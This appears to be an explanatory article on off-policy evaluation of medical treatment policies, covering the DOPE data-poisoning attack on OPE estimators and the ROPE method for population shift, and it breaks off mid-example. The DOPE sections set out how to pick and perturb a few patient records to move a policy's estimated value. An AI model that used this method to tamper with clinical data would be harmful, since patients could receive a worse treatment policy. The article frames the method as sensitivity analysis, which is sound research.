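# Robust off-policy evaluation: the AI4LIFE group's studies of data poisoning and dataset shift

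## How a treatment policy is evaluated from past records

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses records collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as the probability that a patient with a certain blood pressure receives a certain drug. OPE belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and delayed consequences. It matters most in fields such as medicine, where trying out a policy may injure people.

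A hospital could evaluate a new treatment policy by applying it to many patients and averaging the results, but that would mean experimenting on sick people before anyone has evidence that the policy may improve on current care. Researchers therefore turn to historical data first, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. A randomized trial is easier to justify when every arm is already ordinary care. For example, the VASSPR trial (*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*) compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, and the investigators chose both from the range that doctors now use. A policy learned by an algorithm may fall well outside such a range, so someone has to judge from records alone whether it deserves a trial.

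If the estimate of a policy's value is too high, a hospital may adopt a policy that harms its patients. If the estimate is too low, the hospital may reject a policy that would have helped them, and it is unlikely to discover the mistake because nobody then uses the policy.

Two papers from 2022 examine when such an estimate can be trusted. Himabindu Lakkaraju, who leads the AI4LIFE research group at Harvard University, co-authored both. *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents DOPE, an attack framework for studying how far the estimate can move if someone changes a small part of the data before the hospital computes it. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) assumes the records are sound and presents ROPE, a method for estimating how low the policy's value could fall if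 future patients differ from the recorded ones. Either problem alone can make an estimate misleading, so protecting against one does not protect against the other. For example, accurate records can mislead if the patient population has since aged.

Both papers have first authors from outside Harvard. Elita Lobo of the University of New Hampshire led the poisoning paper, with Harvineet Singh of New York University, Marek Petrik of New Hampshire and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University; Lakkaraju is its only Harvard author. Singh led the ROPE paper while a summer fellow at Harvard, with Shalmali Joshi, Finale Doshi-Velez and Lakkaraju, who all worked there. The papers appeared in the same week of August 2022, the poisoning paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and the ROPE paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Oxford. The website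 of ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists an earlier version of the poisoning paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Algorithms*.

### States, actions, rewards and value

Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure during an infection, is the standard example. Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients and divided each stay into four-hour intervals. In each interval, a doctor decides how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

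The *state* is a summary of the patient at that moment, which the researchers built from 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the pair of doses. With five levels for each, there are 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores the result: zero until the last interval, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The doctors' habits form the *behavior policy*, which produced the records, and the new rule is the *evaluation policy*. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward to expect from following it, with later rewards discounted:

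$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in interval $t$, $T$ is the number of intervals, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. In the sepsis study, $\gamma$ was 0.95, the average stay was 13 intervals, and 21% of patients died. The value of the doctors' policy is therefore about $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)\approx 30$. If every patient had survived and stays had been the same length, the value would be about 51.

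A value of this kind describes future patients on average. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish estimating it from determining whether one particular patient would have survived under different treatment, which requires further assumptions about what caused that patient's outcome.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions and rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is hard to meet in medicine, because unless the state includes the trend, two patients with the same blood pressure count as identical even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. The way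 measurements are summarized into states can also change the learned policy. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the policies they learned agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The one-step case is called a *contextual bandit*. A patient with certain features (the context) receives one treatment and has one outcome, and there is no next state.

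### Three families of estimator

Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators from the three usual families of OPE methods. In the formulas below, $i$ indexes the $N$ patients, $\pi$ is the evaluation policy and $\hat\pi_b$ is an estimate of the behavior policy. The function $q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,q(s,a)$ is its average over actions, weighted by their probability under $\pi$.

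**Direct methods** learn $q$ and read the value off it. They rest on the Bellman equation, by which the worth of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the state that follows. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) gives $q$ adjustable parameters $\eta$ and picks the ones that come closest to satisfying this equation in the records:

$$\min_{\eta}\sum_{i,t}\big(q_\eta(s_t^i,a_t^i)-r_t^i-\gamma\,v_\eta(s_{t+1}^i)\big)^2,\qquad \hat V_{\text{BRM}}=\frac1N\sum_i v_\eta(s_0^i)$$

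The poisoning paper's version also weights each squared term by how often the evaluation policy would visit the state, and makes $q$ a linear function of the patient's features. Direct estimates are stable, but every error in the fitted $q$ carries over into them.

**Importance sampling** needs no model of outcomes. It reweights the recorded patients so that they resemble patients under the evaluation policy. The importance weight of patient $i$ up to time $t$ is the probability of the recorded actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy:

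$$\rho_{0:t}^i=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^i|s_k^i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_k^i|s_k^i)}$$

Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) multiplies each reward by the weight of the actions up to that moment, since later actions cannot have affected it:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}^i\,r_t^i$$

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) works with whole histories, whose total discounted reward is $g^i$, and divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS, or CWPDIS in some papers) does the same division separately at each time step:

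$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_{0:T-1}^i\,g^i}{\sum_i\rho_{0:T-1}^i},\qquad \hat V_{\text{CPDIS}}=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i\rho_{0:t}^i\,r_t^i}{\sum_i\rho_{0:t}^i}$$

Normalizing, which means dividing by the sum of the weights, introduces some bias in small samples but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards (for CPDIS, the range at each step).

**Hybrid methods** start from the direct estimate and use importance weights to correct its errors. The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) is

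$$\hat V_{\text{WDR}}=\frac1N\sum_i v(s_0^i)+\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i\rho_{0:t}^i\,\big[r_t^i-q(s_t^i,a_t^i)+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1}^i)\big]}{\sum_i\rho_{0:t}^i}$$

The bracket is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the prediction of $q$. These corrections average to zero if $q$ is exact, and they offset its errors if $q$ is poor but the weights are right. The formula in Lobo and colleagues has $v(s_t)$ where the standard estimator has $\gamma v(s_{t+1})$, and it lacks the factor $\gamma^t$. The example below shows why these differences are probably mistakes in the text.

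| Estimator | Family | Must learn from the records | Normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | Direct | $q$ | No importance weights |
| PDIS | Importance sampling | Behavior policy | No |
| WIS | Importance sampling | Behavior policy | Yes, over whole histories |
| CPDIS | Importance sampling | Behavior policy | Yes, at each time step |
| WDR | Hybrid | $q$ and behavior policy | Yes, at each time step |

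Analysts usually fit the behavior policy to the same records, because nobody writes down the probability with which a doctor would have chosen each treatment. They can skip this step if a computer assigned treatments at random with fixed probabilities.

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently the best. They also found that weighted importance sampling (WIS), though biased, tends to be more accurate than plain importance sampling.

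### An example with five patients

Suppose five patients each face one decision, to treat or not, and the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy treats with probability 0.2 and the evaluation policy with probability 0.8. The one treated patient recovered, as did two of the four untreated patients.

The treated patient has weight $0.8/0.2=4$, and each untreated patient has weight $0.2/0.8=0.25$. The weighted recoveries add up to $4\times1+0.25\times2=4.5$. The plain estimate divides this sum by the number of patients, $4.5/5=0.9$. The normalized estimate divides it by the sum of the weights, $4+4\times0.25=5$, and is also 0.9. The observed recovery rate was 0.6, so the new policy looks far better.

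A direct method gives the same figure. All treated patients recovered and half of the untreated did, so $q$ is 1 for treatment and 0.5 for no treatment, and the value is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. In this one-step setting, the doubly robust correction is $\rho(r-q)$, which sums to zero over the five patients, so the estimate stays at 0.9. The doubly robust formula printed in the poisoning paper would add the value twice and give 1.8, which is impossible because a recovery rate cannot exceed 1.

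The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one patient carries four fifths of the total weight. If that patient had died, all of these estimates would have been 0.1. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is $25/16.25$, or about 1.5 patients.

The plain and normalized estimates are equal here only because the weights sum to five. If two of the five patients had received treatment and all five had recovered, the weights would sum to 8.75, so the plain estimate would be 1.75 and the normalized estimate would be 1.

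### What goes wrong with hospital records

Treatment involves many decisions, and the weights for each one are multiplied together. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. If doctors agree with it 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 1% of 13-step stays match it throughout, and every other stay gets a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients (0.6%) had a nonzero weight under the learned policy, and their stays were unusually short (3.7 intervals against 13). Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

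With so few matches, the variance becomes extreme. The unnormalized estimates in the sepsis study fell outside the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude. The normalized estimates stayed in range but were distorted by selection. One ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no fluids or vasopressors. Estimates from a fitted model varied much less but were too optimistic. A model-based value of 70 discussed in the study would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

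More records would reduce the variance but not the bias from unmeasured confounding, which arises when something missing from the state influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. In the five-patient example, the doctor may have treated the one patient who looked strong enough to tolerate the drug. The recovery would then reflect the patient's strength, and 0.9 would be wrong however many such patients the hospital added. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, and Gottesman and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know the disease.

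Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for preventing clots after a stroke on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The effective sample size was 0.21%, too small for importance sampling, so Rhee used fitted Q evaluation, a direct method that estimates $q$ by repeated regression. With a reward typical of clinical studies, the learned policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0069 ($p=0.048$). Adding a penalty for early neurological decline raised the advantage to 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$), and this result passed a standard sensitivity check for unmeasured confounders by a wide margin. Both rewards, however, included disability three months later, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that baseline condition predicted, the advantage shrank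 to 0.0025 ($p=0.291$).

### How health researchers use OPE now

The most prominent recent case is the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025). Its learned rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. WIS estimated the rule's reward at 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 held-out patients from the original California hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the data from those patients alone could not show which policy was better. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS as the worked example in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians. They point out that a fairly modest unmeasured confounder could account for the lower mortality among patients whose care matched the rule, and they treat OPE as a way to generate hypotheses for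 prospective studies.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, dealt with the shortage of matching records by keeping their policy close to clinicians' practice. The policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of 60 states. Its effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospitalizations, and WIS estimated mortality at 5.7% under the policy, compared with 6.2% under clinicians' practice, though the interval for the difference just included zero. Without this deferral, no candidate policy had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data.

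Most of the estimators in the poisoning paper, or similar ones, are in current use. *Smart Imitator*, a study of sepsis and diabetes treatment, uses CPDIS. *DeepEN* (2025), on feeding patients in intensive care, combines a doubly robust estimator with fitted Q evaluation. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports WIS and WDR alongside two direct estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* modifies WIS to limit the range of the weights, which had become unstable over long sequences.

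*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends reporting every OPE value with its effective sample size. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) also recommends using several estimators, but warns that their agreement is only a diagnostic because they share assumptions about the recorded state and the behavior policy. Zhao's ladder has six rungs, from framing a problem to monitoring a policy in use, and OPE is the third. The fourth is stress testing, which checks whether the estimate holds under plausible changes in the data, the population and the assumptions before any prospective study begins.

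## How far small changes to the records can move the estimate

DOPE searches for small changes to a few records that would shift an OPE estimate as far as possible, then measures the shift. Lobo and colleagues frame the search as an attack by someone who wants a bad policy approved or a good one rejected. The search is also useful when nobody has tampered with the data, because hospital records contain mistakes and an analyst needs to know how much those mistakes could change the estimate.

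An estimate can depend heavily on a single entry. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculated how much an estimate would change if they removed each recorded time step in turn. In data from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, removing one of the 6,863 steps changed the estimate by 29%. That step showed a sharp drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert, received no treatment and had stable readings just before and after. An intensive-care doctor judged the reading to be a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, the step no longer had a large influence.

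### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker in DOPE has the data, the evaluation policy and the discount factor, and knows how the analyst fits the behavior policy and the function $q$. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. Lobo and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that developers often publish healthcare models so that others can check them. In a sensitivity test, the assumption is not a limitation because the analyst already has all this information.

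The attacker may alter at most a share α of the records and move each altered record by at most a distance ε. A record is one time step of one patient, so even a small α can affect many patients. The paper's HIV simulation has 1,000 patients with 50 steps each, so with α at 5% the attacker can alter 2,500 steps, enough for at least two in every patient's history.

Let $x_j$ be the part of record $j$ that the attacker may change, such as the patient's measurements, and let $X$ contain all $n$ of these parts. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the analyst fits to the data by minimizing a loss $L$. For BRM, $\theta$ holds the parameters of $q$ and $L$ is the squared error in the Bellman equation. For the three importance-sampling estimators, $\theta$ holds the parameters of the behavior policy and $L$ is the usual loss of a logistic regression. WDR needs both. The attacker chooses changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$,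 collected in $\Delta$, to solve

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\hat V(\theta_\Delta,\,X+\Delta)-\hat V(\theta_0,\,X)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta_\Delta\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,X+\Delta),\qquad \|\delta_j\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } j,\qquad \#\{j:\delta_j\neq0\}\le\alpha n$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the fit to the original data. An attacker who wants to lower the estimate reverses the sign of the objective.

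The problem has two levels because every candidate change alters the data to which the analyst fits $\theta$, so evaluating the change means fitting the model again. Two-level problems are generally NP-hard when the inner problem is nonlinear, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Choosing which records to change adds a second difficulty, since in the HIV simulation the number of ways to pick 2,500 of the 50,000 steps has more than 4,000 digits.

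### Scoring the records

DOPE avoids both difficulties by treating the estimate as if it responded to small changes in a straight line. Each record gets an influence score, the rate at which the estimate changes as the record changes:

$$I_j=\frac{\partial\hat V}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial\hat V}{\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_j},\qquad H=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta^2}$$

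The first term is the record's direct effect on the formula for the estimate. The second is its indirect effect, since changing the record shifts the fitted $\theta$, which in turn shifts the estimate. The total shift is approximately $\sum_j I_j^\top\delta_j$. The scores require a loss that is twice differentiable and adds up over records, as all five estimators' losses are. Inverting $H$ takes a lot of computation for a large model, but all the records share the product $H^{-1}\,\partial\hat V/\partial\theta$, which a standard shortcut approximates.

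In this approximation no record's contribution depends on what happens to the others, so the best change to each one has a simple formula. It depends on how ε measures distance:

| Limit on the change to one record | Best change | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$: absolute changes add up to at most ε | Move only the feature with the largest absolute score, by ε | ε × largest absolute score |
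| $\ell_2$: ordinary length at most ε | Move in the direction of the score, by ε | ε × length of the score |
| $\ell_\infty$: no feature moves by more than ε | Move every feature by ε, each in the direction of its score | ε × sum of absolute scores |

The factor multiplying ε in the last column is called the *dual norm* of the score. Under the approximation, the best records to change are the αn with the largest dual norms (Theorem 4.1 in the paper).

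Suppose three records with two features each have the scores (3, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 1.5). The attacker may change one record by at most ε = 0.1 in the $\ell_1$ norm, the norm that Lobo and colleagues used in their main experiments. The records' largest absolute scores are 3, 0.5 and 2, so the attacker raises the first record's first feature by 0.1, and the predicted shift is 0.3. If the attacker could change a second record, they would lower the third record's first feature by 0.1, which would add 0.2 to the predicted shift.

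A straight-line approximation is accurate only near the starting point, so a full step may overshoot. In the last stage, a line search, the program multiplies all the changes by a common factor between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest factor at which the estimate still moves in the desired direction. It can repeat the changes on the same records until they bring no further gain.

Changes to rewards would be easier to analyze. If the patients' states and actions are held fixed and $q$ is linear, as it is in the paper, all five estimates are linear in the recorded rewards. The linear approximation is then exact, and choosing the records with the highest scores gives the true worst case. However, the experiments altered only the state features, and the estimates are not linear in those.

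### Why the result is a lower bound

The altered data obey both limits, so the shift the analyst finds by recomputing the estimate on them is a lower bound on the worst permitted shift, however crude the search was. The predicted shift, 0.3 in the example, may not be a lower bound, because the recomputed shift could be smaller.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use the same reasoning in a related test of whether dropping a few observations would overturn a study's conclusion. Rerunning the analysis once without the observations that the approximation picks out gives an exact lower bound on the sensitivity. In a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, they found that removing a single observation changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. They also show that this kind of sensitivity does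 not disappear as the sample grows, and that standard errors do not reveal it.

A large shift under DOPE is thus firm evidence of fragility, but a small one may only mean that the search missed the worst records. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, show how this can happen in ordinary linear regression. They drew 1,000 points with a downward trend and added one extremely distant point, which changed the fitted slope from nearly −1 to nearly 1. The fitted line passes so close to the distant point that its influence score is tiny, so the first-order method dropped a different point. In another example, ten outliers masked one another, because removing any one of them barely moved the line while the other nine remained. Recomputing the scores after each removal solved the second problem but not the first, which required computing the exact effect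 of each removal.

Their examples involve dropping points rather than altering them, and do not involve OPE. But DOPE relies on the same kind of score and ranks the records only once, so it could miss important records for the same reasons. Lobo and colleagues also tried a variant that computes the changes by projecting the influence scores onto the permitted region. Neither version was consistently stronger, so in some cases the published errors are smaller than those a known attack can cause.

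### Five simulated domains

All the data in the paper came from simulators, although its abstract refers to "multiple healthcare and control datasets". Nobody has yet shown how DOPE would affect estimates made from a hospital's records. The Cancer domain simulates tumor growth, and Gottesman and colleagues had used it in their 2020 study. Its state has four variables, and the only decision is whether to give chemotherapy. The HIV domain has six state variables and four treatments. The other three domains are problems from control research: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and crossing a plane from one corner towards the other (Gridworld).

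In each domain, Lobo and colleagues partly trained a policy and used it as the evaluation policy. The behavior policy was the same, except that it took random actions 10% of the time in the HIV domain and 5% of the time in the others. Because the two policies are so similar, evaluation is much easier than in a hospital, where doctors may disagree with a learned policy on a large share of decisions. The researchers fitted $q$ as a linear function and the behavior policy by logistic regression, and raised any fitted probability below 0.01 to 0.01.

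They set ε in units of σ, the typical distance between two states in the data (the root mean square over all pairs). In the main comparison ε was 0.5σ, which can be a large change because the $\ell_1$ limit lets the attacker apply all of it to one feature. If the six HIV features were independent, normally distributed and equally spread, half the typical distance would be about 3.5 standard deviations of a single feature. A change of that size could turn an ordinary blood pressure reading into an alarming one.

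The table gives the percentage change in each estimate, as 95% confidence intervals for the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs).

| Domain | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.09–0.24 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 94.8–98.4 | 0 | 97.2–98.3 | 0 | 25.5–27.3 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
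| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98.4–99.6 | 47.4–98.7 | 0.02–0.03 |

These percentages measure instability by comparing the altered estimate with the unaltered one, not with the policy's true value. A 50% shift could in principle bring a bad estimate closer to the truth, and an estimator that is always wrong by the same amount would show a shift of zero.

No estimator was stable in every environment. The BRM estimate did not change in Cartpole but changed by more than 340% in HIV. The largest change was in the PDIS estimate in Cartpole. The probability floor did not prevent it, because a single step at the floor can multiply a history's weight by 100, and five such steps can multiply it by ten billion. The PDIS estimate changed by a much smaller percentage in Gridworld because the attack pushed it down. Rewards in Gridworld are positive, so a weighted sum of them cannot fall by more than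 100%, and the attack reduced the estimate by nearly that much.

### Random errors and a more exploratory behavior policy

Three simpler attacks help show where the damage comes from. The first changes randomly chosen records in random directions. The second, adapted from the fast gradient sign method, a well-known way to fool image classifiers, changes the data to increase the loss $L$ instead of the error in the estimate. Neither produced a significant error. The third also picks records at random but changes each one by the formula in Theorem 4.1. It did much more damage than the other two, though usually less than DOPE. In Cancer and HIV it came close to DOPE, perhaps because all the records there had similar influence scores, as Lobo and colleagues suggest.

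The direction of the changes therefore matters a great deal, at least in these domains. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, so the results of the first attack are somewhat reassuring about scattered typing errors. They are not reassuring about systematic errors, such as those from a miscalibrated monitor, or about data with one dominant record, like the blood-pressure reading above.

Another test varied how often the behavior policy in HIV acted at random. Lobo and colleagues altered 5% of the records, again with ε = 0.5σ, and averaged over five runs:

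| Random actions | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 334% | 0.006% | 1.6% | 0.22% | 118% |
| 25% | 427% | 0% | 2.6% | 0.06% | 1,489% |

With more random actions, fewer records resembled what the evaluation policy would do, and the estimates that depend on a fitted $q$ became more fragile. Hospital data usually lie further from the evaluation policy than the data in either row, so the main results may understate the problem for BRM and WDR.

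### Why normalized weights resist, and when they fail

WIS and CPDIS, which both normalize their weights, hardly moved in four of the five domains. The earlier five-patient example, in which the plain and normalized estimates were both 0.9, shows why.

Suppose altered records lower the treated patient's fitted probability of treatment from 0.2 to 0.01, while the four untreated patients, two of whom recovered, keep their weights of 0.25. The treated patient's weight rises from 4 to $0.8/0.01=80$, and the estimates become

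$$\text{plain: }\frac{80+0.5}{5}=16.1,\qquad\text{normalized: }\frac{80+0.5}{80+1}\approx0.994$$

The plain estimate makes no sense as a recovery rate. The normalized estimate has barely moved, because the inflated weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The normalized estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, a property that *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses to bound the error of such estimates.

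Inflated weights like these can occur without an attacker. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that a badly calibrated model of the behavior policy can make OPE highly inaccurate, and that deep neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities on sepsis data.

In the example, the alteration raises the treated patient's share of the total weight from 80% to almost 99%, so the normalized estimate is essentially one person's outcome. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalization helps by reducing the importance of any single data point, but it does not do so here. If that patient had died, the plain estimate would have been 0.1 both before and after the alteration, while the normalized estimate would have fallen from 0.1 to $0.5/81\approx0.006$, a drop of 94%. Normalization limits the estimate's range, but a few altered weights can still move it almost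 anywhere within that range.

Mountain Car is the exception in the experiments: WIS moved by 100% and CPDIS by 47–99%. The paper does not explain why, but the length of the simulated histories may be part of the reason. Mountain Car has three actions and 5% random moves, so the behavior policy matches the evaluation policy at about 97% of steps. Over 150 steps, only about 0.6% of histories would match throughout, or one or two of the 250 in the data (more if many runs ended early). Normalization does little to protect an estimate that rests on so few histories. Few matches cannot be the whole explanation, because WIS was stable in HIV, where by the same calculation only about 2% of histories would match. Still, 0.6% is also the proportion of test patients who matched the learned policy in the sepsis study, so WIS may not be as stable on hospital data as it was in HIV.

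WDR also normalizes its weights, yet its estimate moved by 140–893% in HIV. It also uses the fitted $q$, and a linear $q$ can take any value, so the attacker can shift the estimate without changing the weights. Some hybrid estimators avoid this. *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a normalized one whose estimate always stays between zero and twice the largest possible reward.

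### How many records did the attack alter?

The accepted conference version of Lobo and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures for how much of the data was altered to produce large errors. The introduction reports errors above 340% in HIV and 100% in Mountain Car after altering 3–5% of the states. The main results table contains these errors, but its caption gives α = 1.0. That would mean every record if α is a share, or 1% if it is a percentage, as the algorithm's description calls it. Another passage reports that altering "only 0.05%" of the data was enough for a significant error.

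The figure of 0.05% is probably a slip for α = 0.05, since the same page describes that setting as 5%. For HIV, the test that varied the share of random actions also supports reading the main table as 5%. With α = 0.05, the BRM estimate moved by 334% when 5% of actions were random and by 427% when 25% were. The main experiment used 10% random actions, and its interval of 343–441% is about what one would expect for a share between those two. The intervals for WDR and PDIS also fit. No comparable check exists for the other four domains, so quoting their errors as the effect of altering 5% of the records requires a warning that the percentage is uncertain.

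Other discrepancies affect how far a reader can rely on the details:

- The text describes five datasets per domain, but the results refer to ten.
- It names HIV as a domain where PDIS suffered significant errors, although the table shows only 1.4–2.4%. The large errors were in Cartpole, Mountain Car and Gridworld.
- The text assigns the main comparison with simpler attacks to Gridworld, and the caption assigns it to HIV.
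- The main text omits the minus sign in the indirect part of the influence score, which the appendix includes.
- The printed rule for the $\ell_1$ limit picks the largest score instead of the largest absolute score. For the record scored (−2, 1.5), it would change the wrong feature and gain 0.15 instead of 0.2.

The two errors in the formulas are easy to correct and may not be in the program that produced the results. Anyone who implements DOPE from the paper should use the corrected formulas and report α as a count of altered records.

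Altering only state features also leaves out errors in the recorded rewards, which later work has concentrated on. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies policy evaluation when an adversary corrupts a fraction of the rewards, and *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) deals with outlying rewards and errors in the estimated behavior policy.

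## How to estimate a policy's value when the population may change

Even an estimate from accurate records can be too high if future patients are older or sicker than the recorded ones. An analyst who cannot predict the future population can specify a set of plausible distributions for it, called the *uncertainty set*, and report the policy's lowest value over that set. If the true future distribution is in the set, the policy will do at least that well, apart from sampling error. Statisticians call this approach distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

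The hard part is choosing the set. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020), by Nian Si and colleagues, lets the distributions of patients and outcomes shift together, as does a later refinement, *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022). The resulting sets contain many implausible scenarios, such as ones where the same kind of patient responds much worse to the same drug. Any of these scenarios can lower the worst-case value enough to rule out a useful policy.

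Singh and colleagues argue that real shifts are often narrower. They compared census data from ten US states, intensive-care data from 11 hospitals, and business loans from before and after 2006. For each feature, they tested whether its distribution given all the other features differed between two datasets. In the loan data, only 4 of 28 features had changed, and only a few pairs of states differed in every feature. These counts support a narrower uncertainty set, but ROPE also assumes that a treatment works equally well in both places, which the counts do not show.

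ROPE grew out of RISe (Robustness with Intersection Sets), a method that Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*. RISe allows only limited shifts, and only in variables that an expert has marked on a diagram of causes and effects. It combines adversarial methods, which limit the size of a shift but let it affect every variable, with causal methods, which restrict shifts to the marked variables but don't limit their size. RISe assumes that the data include every confounder and that no other variable in the diagram causes the marked ones. The 2022 paper replaced the diagram with an expert's list of features, dropped a part about ordinary prediction and added an error bound. It kept the policy-evaluation experiments and their numbers.

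### The method for a single decision

The expert names the features $Z$ that may change, such as age, and the analyst chooses δ, the smallest share of the original population that the worst case may rest on. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ a possible future one, the uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with

$$\frac{Q(Z)}{P(Z)}\le\frac1\delta\quad\text{for every value of }Z$$

At δ = 0.8, no group can become more than 1.25 times as common as it was, and at δ = 0.4 the limit is 2.5 times. The new policy now chooses the treatment. Given $Z$, everything else has the same distribution as in the records, including patients' other features and their response to each treatment.

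The paper's definition of the set also uses δ for a limit on the logarithm of this ratio. A lower δ would then mean a smaller shift. But in the experiments a lower δ gives a lower value, so δ must be the share there.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply each patient's outcome $Y$ by the importance weight $W$, which corrects for the change of policy.
2. Average these weighted outcomes over patients with the same $Z$. The result, $m(z)=\mathbb{E}[WY\,|\,Z=z]$, is the new policy's expected outcome for that group.
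3. Average $m$ over the worst δ share of the original population.

For rewards, where higher is better, the third step is

$$V_{\text{robust}}=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\eta-m(Z))_+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The best η is the threshold that separates the worst δ share from the rest. This quantity is the lower *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), and Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define it in an equivalent form. Singh and colleagues print a different formula:

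$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(m(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

It averages the highest δ share of values, which is the worst case for losses but the best case for rewards. To use it on rewards, an analyst has to negate them first and then negate the result.

### An example with two age groups

Suppose all the weights are 1. Half the patients are young, and 90% of them recover. The other half are old, and 50% of them recover. The average recovery rate is 70%.

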